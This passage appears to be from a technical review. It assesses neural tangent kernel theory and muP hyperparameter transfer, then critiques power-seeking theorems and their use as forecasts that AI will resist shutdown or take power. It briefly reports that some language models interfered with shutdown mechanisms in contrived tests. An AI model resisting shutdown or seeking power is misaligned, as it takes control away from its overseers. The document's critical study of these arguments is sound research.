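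Arora and colleagues' own theorem gives an explicit width for half of the result, namely that the kernel at the start of training is close to its limit. For L hidden layers, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the width must be at least of the order of

(L⁶ / ε⁴) × ln(L/δ)

With three hidden layers, a 1% chance of failure and a tolerance equal to 10% of the kernel's largest value, the sufficient width is about 42 million units per layer, leaving out a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For the trained network, the paper proves only that a width given by some polynomial in the number of examples and several other quantities is enough.

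A network may match the theory at a much smaller width than a proof requires. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues compared real networks with their linear approximations during training. A network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes, followed the linear prediction closely, even for individual weights. So did a residual network, a common image architecture, with 1,024 channels trained on all of CIFAR-10. They concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may behave this way.

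But they used small learning rates and mostly small datasets, which favoured the theory. The approximation got worse as the dataset grew, though extra width could compensate. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the network and its linear approximation could also diverge late in training. Real language models are only moderately wide and have enormous datasets, a combination that makes the approximation worse.

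### Kernels against trained networks

If practical networks were close to the infinite-width limit, replacing one with its exact kernel should barely change accuracy. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across an image. This let them calculate the predictions of a fully trained infinite network without training anything. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) took finite networks with seven or eight times the usual number of channels and forced them to behave linearly.

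| Architecture, tested on CIFAR-10 | Fixed kernel or linearized | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, no pooling (Arora and colleagues) | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| 21 layers, no pooling (Arora and colleagues) | 64.1% | 75.6% |
| 3 layers with pooling (Arora and colleagues) | 70.5% | 63.8% |
| 11 layers with pooling (Arora and colleagues) | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Widened VGG-11 (Chizat and colleagues) | 61.7% | 89.7% |
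| Widened ResNet (Chizat and colleagues) | 56.7% | 91.0% |

The 77.4% was a record for a fixed kernel on this dataset, about 10 points above the previous best. The kernel also correctly predicts that pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image, improves accuracy. But it fails to predict the benefit of depth. Without pooling, going from 3 layers to 21 added almost 16 points to the real network's accuracy and nothing to the kernel's. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits, and that theories based on the NTK probably can't fully explain why neural networks succeed.

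These comparisons left out techniques such as batch normalization and data augmentation, which improve ordinary networks. Chizat and colleagues did use augmentation, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Arora and colleagues'.

Chizat and colleagues also showed that the linear behaviour comes from scaling rather than from width itself. If a network's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the parameters need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the labels. Almost any smooth model is practically linear over such a short distance. They call this "lazy training". Widening a network leads to lazy training only if the weights are scaled in certain ways.

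Slow training explains part of the gap in the last two rows. The linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy even on their training images, although they had more than enough parameters to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute a similar failure in a related experiment to poor conditioning, meaning that some values of λ are far smaller than others, as with the two similar images. So a theorem that guarantees zero training loss can be correct even if no run of realistic length reaches it. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by solving the kernel equations exactly, so their experiment is the cleaner test of what a fixed kernel can learn.

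### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

With a fixed kernel, the architecture and random starting weights determine which images count as similar before training begins. Two photographs of the same breed of dog, one on grass and one on a sofa, may get a low similarity score because few of their pixels match. Training can change how much each photograph influences predictions, but not the similarity score. An ordinary network can learn to respond to the ears and ignore the background. This change in a network's internal representations during training is called feature learning.

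In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues separated the effect of feature learning from that of the architecture. They trained a small residual network normally for a while, computed its kernel, and continued with the linear model that this kernel defines. Freezing the kernel before any training gives the NTK. Waiting three or four epochs (passes through the training data) before freezing it reduced the error by at least a factor of three. After 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs, the frozen kernel did about as well as full normal training. Every version was a linear model built from the same architecture, so the improvement must come from what the kernel had learned from the data.

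The NTK theorem assumes tiny gradient steps as well as infinite width, so large steps might have caused the gap. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with extremely low learning rates. A substantial gap remained when they froze the kernel in the first few epochs, which is when the kernel changes fastest.

Chizat and colleagues give a simple example in which laziness hurts a network's performance. They generated labels with a "teacher" network of three hidden units and trained larger networks to imitate it. When the starting weights were small, the hidden units moved during training until they pointed in the same directions as the teacher's. When the starting weights were large, the network fitted the training examples while its units hardly moved, and it did worse on new examples.

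How much weight the theorem deserves depends on the claim it is used to support. It shows one way gradient descent can fit a huge network to its training data despite the complicated shape of the loss, which had been a real puzzle. But it should add very little confidence to claims about what a practical network learns internally. Interpretability researchers study the internal representations of trained models, and infinite width with this scaling removes the learned structure they want to explain, since each hidden unit keeps essentially the random response it started with.

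Safety arguments sometimes use kernel approximations too, for example to explain how training passes traits from one model to another. Anyone making such an argument should check that the kernel hardly changes during that training. Comparing the kernel before and after is a start, but Fort and colleagues' freezing experiment is a better test because it shows whether the change affects performance. The approximation may be more accurate for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network. Fort and colleagues found that after the first few epochs, a frozen kernel described training at low learning rates well. They studied only image classifiers, though, so the test should still be run on language models.

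### A scaling that keeps features moving

Yang and Hu showed in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) that infinitely wide networks can learn features if the weights and learning rates scale with width in a different way. The rule for this scaling is called a parametrization, and theirs is the maximal update parametrization, or μP.

The table shows the difference in the toy network. It gives the approximate effect of one training step when the network has 10,000 hidden units, the input is 1, the input weights start at about 1 and the error signal has size 1.

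| Scaling | Size of output weights at start | Learning rate, input weights | Learning rate, output weights | Change in output | Change in each hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one fixed rate | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Kernel theory | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.01 |
| μP | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 2 | 1 |

With standard scaling, the default in deep learning software, the output explodes, and more so the wider the network. Lowering the learning rate prevents this, but how much to lower it depends on the width. The kernel theory's scaling also prevents the explosion, but the hidden units barely change. With μP, the output weights start much smaller and the input weights learn much faster, so both the output and the hidden units change by an amount that doesn't depend on the width.

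These rates are for plain gradient descent. For Adam, the type of optimizer most language-model developers use, μP keeps the input layer's learning rate constant and divides the hidden and output layers' rates by the width.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. They usually do this by trying several values, which is too expensive for the largest models. Yang and colleagues proposed tuning a small model in μP and copying its hyperparameters to a large one.

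They explain the idea with sums of random numbers. The sum of n random numbers with an average of zero and a typical size of 1 has a typical size of √n. If we want to multiply the sum by a constant c so that the result has a typical size of 1, the best c is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.01 for n = 10,000, so a value tuned on the small sum is wrong for the large one. But if c is written as α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases. Similarly, if a network's behaviour at a given setting approaches a limit as the width grows, the best setting should approach a limit too.

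This argument doesn't prove that a width of 256 is close enough to the limit. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, call the hope of transfer a heuristic without guarantees. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof of transfer across widths in 2026, and it covers only networks whose layers are all linear. So for most of its history, transfer was a prediction suggested by the theory and supported by experiments.

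In early experiments, Yang and colleagues widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units. With standard scaling, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten, and the small network's best rate gave very bad results on the large one. With μP, the best rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192.

They then applied the method to language models:

| Small model | Large model | Total cost of tuning |
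|---|---|---|
| 13 million parameters | BERT-large, 350 million | About the same as pre-training BERT-large once |
| 40 million parameters | GPT-3 architecture, 6.7 billion | 7% of the cost of pre-training the large model |

Both large models beat the published results for the originals. That is good evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence that it found the best settings, because the originals may have been poorly tuned and nobody could afford to search at full size. The experiments across many widths test the prediction more directly.

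Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models whose developers used variants of μP, and some commercial developers probably use similar scaling. Meta, for example, used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. μP has done much better than the NTK at out-of-sample prediction. Its specific claim about networks larger than any its users had tuned has often held.

### Testing the explanation

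Whether transfer works for the reason given in the derivation of μP is a separate question. The derivation depends on alignment, meaning how closely a layer's weights, and the updates to them, line up with its inputs. It assumes that the updates line up with the inputs and that the weights don't. When an update lines up with n inputs, their effects on a unit add up in proportion to n. When it doesn't, they mostly cancel, and the total grows only as √n. If the assumption holds, an update of a given size relative to the weights has more effect in a wider network, so μP cuts the relative size of the updates to a quarter when the width grows 16-fold.

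Kosson and colleagues measured alignment while training language models with the LLaMA architecture and found that the assumption held only briefly. For most of training, the weights and the updates lined up with the inputs about equally well at every width. A relative update of a given size then had about the same effect in narrow and wide networks, so wider networks did not need smaller relative updates.

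Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, kept the updates at the right size. Over time, the relative size of the updates settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. When width increases 16-fold, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative size of the updates falls to a quarter of what it was, as the theory prescribes. In a variant called independent weight decay, λ rises 16-fold as η falls, so ηλ and the relative size of the updates stay the same, contrary to the theory.

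In models of up to 1 billion parameters, learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay, which departed from the theory later in training. They transferred badly with standard weight decay, which followed the theory throughout. Yang and colleagues had listed weight decay among the settings that their method does not transfer.

The infinite-width assumption is a large part of the reason. Each update combines the gradients from a whole batch of tokens. A token's own contribution to the update lines up perfectly with its input, and the other tokens' contributions add interference. In a simplified calculation with uncorrelated gradients, the interference is about √(B/n) times as large as the token's own contribution, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the width. The interference vanishes as n goes to infinity with B fixed. In Kosson and colleagues' experiments,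 B was 1,048,576 and n was at most 6,144, so the interference would be at least 13 times as large as the token's own contribution. Early in training the gradients are strongly correlated, which is why the assumption holds for a while.

Kosson and colleagues suggest that μP mainly helps by providing extra warmup. In warmup, developers commonly start with a low learning rate and raise it, because large early steps can destabilize training. With independent weight decay and a 16-fold increase in width, μP starts the relative updates at a sixteenth of the size they would otherwise have and lets them recover gradually. When they removed μP's scaling and added an explicit warmup with a similar shape, learning rates could still transfer well, though the substitute sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Just lengthening the usual linear warmup didn't work. *How to Set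 the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites recent findings that μP is effective mainly early in training and needs changes to weight decay to stay effective for longer.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) credit a different component. They point out that μP's derivation assumes a fixed number of training steps as the width grows, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. Under a common rule for scaling data with model size, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of steps.

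To find out why μP works anyway, they tested all 16 combinations of four differences between it and standard scaling for language models. Almost all the benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers. In their standard version, this rate falls as the width grows, and training becomes unstable. Correcting this rate made standard scaling about as good as μP, and introducing the same fault into μP made its training unstable.

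This result supports part of the derivation. A hidden unit sums contributions from the whole width of the layer below, so its learning rate has to fall as the width grows. The embedding layer looks up one row for each token and sums nothing, so its rate should stay the same. The theory was right about these rates, but some of its other requirements seem unnecessary.

Kalra and Barkeshli also found that weight decay isn't always necessary, since some very stable versions transferred reliably without it. Adding it didn't make an unstable version transfer reliably. The disagreement with Kosson and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two groups varied different things. Kosson and colleagues reinterpret dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the width as warmup. All 16 of Kalra and Barkeshli's combinations include that division, so their experiments don't test whether it matters.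 They also used one dataset, one random seed per configuration and models of up to about 1 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for much larger models.

A rough calculation shows how weakly a recipe's success can support the stated reason for it. Suppose a reader gives that reason a 50% chance of being right. Good transfer is 90% likely if it is right and 60% likely if something else is at work, since engineers tend to keep recipes that work, whatever the reason. Seeing good transfer then raises the reader's confidence from 50% to only 60%. But transfer has also been found to be poor when the updates follow the theory throughout training. If that finding had a 10% chance under the stated reason and an 80% chance otherwise, the reader's confidence falls to about 16%. These numbers are illustrative, but with any similar numbers, one experiment that distinguishes between the explanations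 outweighs a long record of successful use.

Papers that use μP don't always make this separation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that μP and its extensions "guarantee consistent improvement" as models get wider, which is more than the theory proves. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) treats it as established that preserving feature learning is fundamental to transfer. Some evidence supports this. In Kosson and colleagues' experiments, learning rates transferred well when representations changed at the same relative rate in narrow and wide networks, but μP's scaling rule produced this match only at the start of training.

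The explanation matters only to developers who change a tested configuration. Someone who trusted the derivation would have had no reason to adjust weight decay with width, and would have got poor transfer on long runs. The optimizer may change next, and Kosson and colleagues expect that newer ones such as Muon can keep the alignment of updates low and constant throughout training. If so, the scaling rule for Adam would be wrong for them from the first step.

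## Power-seeking theorems

Power-seeking theorems start from a reward function, which gives every situation a score, and describe the behaviour that would earn the most reward. They mostly leave out training, whereas theorems about very wide networks describe how training changes a network.

The worry behind power-seeking theorems is older than language models. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents with very different goals would adopt similar means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Critics suspected that people were imagining machines with human instincts.

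Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which went through several revisions before appearing at NeurIPS in 2021. The paper's main result is that in finite environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. How worrying this is depends largely on what "most" means.

### Measuring power in a small environment

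The proof concerns Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. The agent always knows which state it is in. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of future rewards, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as one now.

In the paper's small example, the agent can enter a shutdown state it can never leave, go left into one pair of states, or go right into another pair. On the right, it can stay in either state indefinitely. On the left, it can stay in only one of the two and must leave the other after each visit.

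Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, and write it in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average is over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

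Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent collects the same reward r forever, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2.

From the lower right-hand state, the agent can settle in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, so the same calculation gives the average of the larger of two random rewards. The chance that both are below x is x², so this average is ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3. The left-hand state where the agent can stay falls in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can collect the other state's reward only every second step.

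A state's POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only for shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that one state usually has more POWER than another without first choosing a distribution.

### What "most" means

They did this by permuting rewards, or assigning the same rewards to different states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, gives a simplified example from Pac-Man. The game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, with an apple or with a cherry. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the reward of 10 in two of them, so survival is optimal in the other four.

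The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permuted versions. "Most reward functions favour right over left" means that in every orbit, ignoring ties, at least as many versions favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues prove that the reverse statement fails under an additional condition, so in at least one orbit, more versions favour right than left.

The proof works by swapping rewards. In the small example, the right-hand side contains a copy of everything the agent can do on the left, plus something extra. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of each left-hand state and its counterpart on the right makes right better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

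Exact copies are rare in realistic environments. A second theorem, for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, compares only the long-run patterns in which the agent can end up. It implies that for most reward functions, optimal policies don't settle permanently in any given state if others are available. An agent that enters a shutdown state stays there, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

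This condition is still restrictive. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random. Walking into a ghost leads to one particular final screen for certain, but a player who survives for a while can no longer guarantee any particular one. The options after surviving no longer contain an exact copy of the options after dying, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet, and leave environments that are only "almost similar" to future work.

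It isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With random rewards, the action that leads to less POWER is optimal two-thirds of the time, because for most goals the state with more POWER is a detour.

The theorem is most convincing as an answer to critics who attributed power-seeking to human instincts, because the proof shows an incentive to avoid shutdown without assuming fear or ambition. But one example, such as a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, would have been enough to make that point. The theorem adds a claim about how common the incentive is, and that claim depends on counting every permutation of the reward function equally. Turner and colleagues note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

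### From the theorem to the warning

People usually cite the theorem to support a much larger claim, that trained AI systems will resist shutdown and take power from humans. Getting from the theorem to that claim takes several more steps of argument.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| In suitable finite environments, optimal policies avoid shutdown for most permutations of the reward | Turner and colleagues proved it |
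| Farsighted optimal policies accumulate resources at other agents' expense | Turner and colleagues' conjecture |
| Trained policies behave enough like optimal ones | Turner and colleagues expected it, without a proof |
| The goal a system learns is like a random pick from the permutations | Readers added it, and a later theorem assumes it |
| The system seeks enough power to disempower humanity | Readers added it |

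In an early version of the paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources, but in the later version they offer this only as a conjecture. They also warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is a reason to doubt that rewards are arbitrary. These caveats are appropriate, but none of them appear in the paper's title, and many more people read titles than discussion sections.

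Suppose a reader sees a 10% chance that a trained system resembles an optimal policy for a randomly permuted reward and, before reading the proof, was 80% sure that such a policy would avoid shutdown. The proof removes the 20% doubt about such a policy, so it adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the reader's confidence that the trained system will avoid shutdown. For the theorem to add more, researchers had to bring its assumptions closer to real training.

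### Doing without optimality

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument doesn't need an optimal policy. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, n permutations of it make B more likely than A, and all the settings produced this way are different. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because the reward for death can be swapped with the reward for either fruit.

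Many procedures meet this condition. One is an algorithm that tries each action, learns its reward and then picks the best one. Another picks a final outcome at random. It usually keeps Pac-Man alive because Pac-Man is alive in more of the outcomes, so a procedure can "seek" power in this sense without having a goal. A procedure that always makes the same choice is not retargetable.

The main example in Turner and Tadepalli's paper is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items and avoids traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, whatever the items are worth. A better explorer could stay for the key in the first room or leave for a sword elsewhere. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable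 in this way and will therefore produce agents that seek power in the real world.

In the same game, the theorem's prediction depends on what the rewards attach to. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down the ladder. If permuting the rewards changes which *move* the agent prefers, the theorem predicts that the agent will usually die, because four of the five moves are fatal. If permuting them changes which *final outcome* it prefers, the theorem predicts that it will usually survive. Turner and Tadepalli point out this distinction themselves, and they think that agents retargetable only over moves are less worrying but also less useful.

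Turner and Tadepalli replace the false assumption that training finds an optimal policy with the assumption that changing the reward redirects behaviour towards different outcomes. This is an improvement because researchers can test the new assumption by training the same model repeatedly with rearranged rewards. They support it with proofs and informal arguments about the game rather than with such an experiment.

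### Goals that fit the training data

An agent may also learn a goal that differs from its training reward. In the game CoinRun, the coin always sat at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the training data perfectly. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this problem with a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on.

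Suppose shutting down gives a reward of T once, and the agent can instead keep revisiting another state that gives r each time. With later visits discounted, the total reward from revisiting is rV, where V is greater than 1 if the agent is farsighted enough. If shutting down is optimal, T must be at least rV, so T is greater than r. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on gives at least TV and shutting down gives only r, so the agent carries on. If there are n states that the agent can revisit in this way, every goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n goals that favour avoiding it. Of the goals that make one option better than the other, at least n/(n + 1) therefore favour carrying on, which is 90% for nine such states and 99% for ninety-nine.

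| Theorem | Assumption it drops | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli | The agent is optimal | Permuting the training settings redirects behaviour from one set of outcomes to another |
| Krakovna and Kramar | The agent's goal is its training reward | The agent learns some goal, drawn uniformly from those that fit its training, and pursues it optimally; rewards are never negative; the agent is farsighted; no path leads from the new situation back to a familiar state |

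Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. The uniform draw is the hardest to accept. The agent can't return to any familiar state, so its training rewards don't limit what it values from then on, and the theorem in effect describes a learner whose training has taught it nothing about new situations.

A labelling picked at random from all those that fit the training images would get only about 10% of new CIFAR-10 images right. Ordinary networks do far better, so training is evidently much more likely to produce some of the functions that fit its data than others. The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal, but it was simple and closely related to the intended one.

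Training could strongly favour either goals that accept shutdown or goals that avoid it. Suppose each goal that accepts shutdown is w times as likely to result from training as each goal that avoids it, and there are n times as many goals that avoid it. The chance that training produces a goal that avoids shutdown is then n/(n + w). For n = 99, this chance is 99% if w is 1, 50% if w is 99, and about 1% if w is 10,000. The theorem gives a value for n, but researchers would have to learn w from experiments on training.

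### Turner's reassessment

Turner has become a severe critic of his own theorems. By his later account, the 2021 paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the thing that agents optimize, and the 2022 paper makes it to a lesser degree. A basic reinforcement learning update shows what he means:

change in parameters = η × A × gradient of the log-probability of the action

Here η is the learning rate, and A is how much better the outcome scored than expected. The reward affects the update only through A, which sets the update's size and direction. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely, but the formula does not require the network to represent the reward, let alone pursue it in new situations. The 2022 paper makes a similar point in a footnote, and Turner reports adding disclaimers to the 2021 paper too.

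This objection concerns what a trained policy is, so it would hold even if training were much better at raising reward. It means that a paper can't go from "most reward functions make X optimal" to "most trained agents will do X" without evidence about how training turns rewards into goals. Some trained models may still pursue reward, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

Turner also came to reject attempts to predict what training will produce by counting the functions that would fit. He joked that he was an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them. He regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems, but he is still fond of the mathematics and hasn't withdrawn it. He defended the 2022 results as informative about agents that choose by consequences, such as how many diamonds a decision will lead to, and thought the results had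 a chance of applying to realistic training.

He also remained worried about people who deliberately turn models into autonomous agents and give them large projects. The theorems' assumptions look most plausible for such agents, because they have to choose actions by their results. Even so, the person who sets the project chooses its goal, and doesn't do so by shuffling outcomes at random.

### Random desires

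In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the random goals for the sake of argument, but distinguishes between the value of having something and the wisdom of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. A proof that power is useful therefore doesn't establish that agents will pursue it.

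He then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are random. The agent has definite preferences, but we don't know them. We have no reason to expect it to like any one possible world more than any other, and learning how much it likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another. In any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts it is biased towards those that leave less to chance. If its desires follow a bell curve, the spread of possible values for an act is proportional to

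√(p₁² + p₂² + … )

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to. An act with one certain result has a spread of 1, and an act with four equally likely results has a spread of 1/2. Acts with a wider spread are likelier to come out best, and also likelier to come out worst.

Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. The second agrees with Turner and colleagues' result. But he finds no general bias towards survival or resources. A novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by living than by dying, so the biases can favor opposite choices. When a critic asked which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, Gallow said he had no idea.

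His even odds between any two acts are compatible with a strong tendency to survive. In the Pac-Man example, a random agent is equally likely to prefer death to the apple or the apple to death, and the same is true of every other pair. It still stays alive two-thirds of the time, because staying alive lets it choose between two fruits. Whether agents tend to avoid shutdown depends on whether most of the best *plans* start with staying switched on, and comparing plans two at a time can't show whether they do.

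The assumption that desires are independent is also questionable, because real goals tend to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that likes paperclips likes nearly all the worlds with many paperclips, and a factory helps it reach many of them. Gallow agrees that his probability distribution is the right thing to object to, but he wants critics to say which one they would use instead. That is a fair request, and it also applies to anyone who cites the 2021 theorem as a forecast.

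Tarsney (2025) gives the best positive reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He drops the assumption that rewards add up over time and allows any utility function over final outcomes. If one position offers every prospect that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose it. Survival is such a position if a living agent could bring about whatever would follow its death just by doing nothing. If the extra prospects extend in every direction, as with a resource that helps with any goal, the agent is practically certain to choose the position that offers more and will even take a small risk to reach it.

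Real options are rarely nested so neatly, since most choices open some doors and close others. When one set of options contains only a rearranged copy of another, Tarsney can prove only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. He gives an example where the odds stay even:

| Option | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
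| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down lets the agent choose between a rearranged copy of the upper prospect and one additional prospect. But the agent prefers both lower prospects to the upper one exactly when it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, so the additional prospect never changes whether it goes down. Tarsney concludes that the idea of convergence contains some truth but is often no help in predicting behaviour, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. He expects it to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

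### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the use of the 2021 theorem in arguments for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. He first objects that those arguments need agents that pursue power to a catastrophic degree, whereas the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance mainly responds to the claim that we could always switch off a system that was trying to take over, and gives no reason to think the system would try. Thorstad notes that money helps him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too.

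In their defence, Turner and colleagues called the step to resources a conjecture, and an AI system that resists shutdown is a serious problem even if it never aims to rule anyone. One could also argue that an agent can't reliably avoid shutdown without some control over the people who can switch it off. But that argument needs premises about the agent's abilities and other values that the theorem doesn't provide, so Thorstad's objection succeeds against the catastrophic argument.

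His second objection is an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states. There the agent does things like counting sheep, and it can never return. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If agents would in fact go there, the danger has an easy fix. But if the prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would see Dreamland as essentially shutdown, then counting states was never a good way to predict what agents will do.

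The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. With one way to die and two fruits, surviving is optimal in two-thirds of the permutations. If death is instead described as four different "game over" screens, there are six outcomes, and the best one is a death in two-thirds of the permutations, even though only the description of the game has changed.

A defender could reply that the states should be the ones that goals distinguish, and that an agent free in the outside world could count sheep there too, so the outside world already contains a copy of Dreamland and much more. This is the best reply, and it may well be right about powerful agents. But the defender can then no longer claim to know nothing about the agent's goals, because counting the states requires knowing which differences the agent cares about.

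Thorstad's third objection is that permuted values don't affect behaviour, because an agent acts on the values it has. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but we can't infer from this how likely he was to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more dangerous.

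The permutations are most naturally read as our uncertainty about what training will produce. Turner tried to make the argument more robust by considering beliefs that give simple reward functions more probability. A short program for a reward function under which an agent accepts shutdown becomes a program for one under which it avoids shutdown if we add an instruction to swap some states. The second program is only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity can't rule it out. But if the swap takes 20 extra bits, the proof guarantees only that the shutdown-avoiding reward functions get at least about a millionth as much probability as the shutdown-accepting ones, though the true figure could be much higher.

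Thorstad, too, has little evidence that training favours decent values. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it said no. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary plan is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with real opportunities. But his objection doesn't depend on this anecdote, because anyone who uses the theorem as a forecast has to show that training could easily have produced the permuted goals.

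### Citations and tests

Even careful authors can easily lose a theorem's qualifications when citing it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a capable agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken human oversight, because people might revoke the goal. Clark notes that the 2021 theorem covers most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, and that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic, not experimental. But the summary describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible, and lists learned goals among the settings. Krakovna and Kramar's proof for learned goals assumes a uniform draw that nobody has observed in training.

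Clark goes further in the introduction and counts power-seeking among tendencies that are "measurable, predictable, and in some cases emergent properties of current systems." But Clark also calls it an open question whether frontier models represent shutdown as a cost. In the central argument, Clark derives the incentive directly from the assumption that the goal takes time to achieve, and cites the theorems only as corroboration.

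In contrived tests, some language models have interfered with mechanisms for switching them off. This direct evidence should make anyone more confident that trained models can resist shutdown, whatever they think of the theorem. But a model might do this for reasons that don't involve a goal drawn at random from an orbit: training may have rewarded finishing tasks, which shutdown would prevent; its instructions may have been ambiguous; or it may have been imitating stories about AI.

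One way to test the theorems' mechanism would be to train many copies of a model, with the same rewards assigned to different outcomes in each copy. The result on the training tasks would be close to trivial: if three of four outcomes require staying on and every copy learns to reach its highest-reward outcome, three-quarters of the copies will stay on. Testing the copies in new situations, where training had never rewarded or punished shutdown, would be more informative. If resistance to shutdown became more common there as the number of outcomes that require staying on increased, counting outcomes would have predicted something about trained models. If resistance depended mainly on the wording of the instructions or on which tasks the copies had practised, the theorems would explain little of it.

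## The theorem behind subliminal learning

The power-seeking theorems became well known before anyone had tested their mechanism on trained models. The subliminal learning experiments were surprising on their own, and the theorem was published with them as an explanation.

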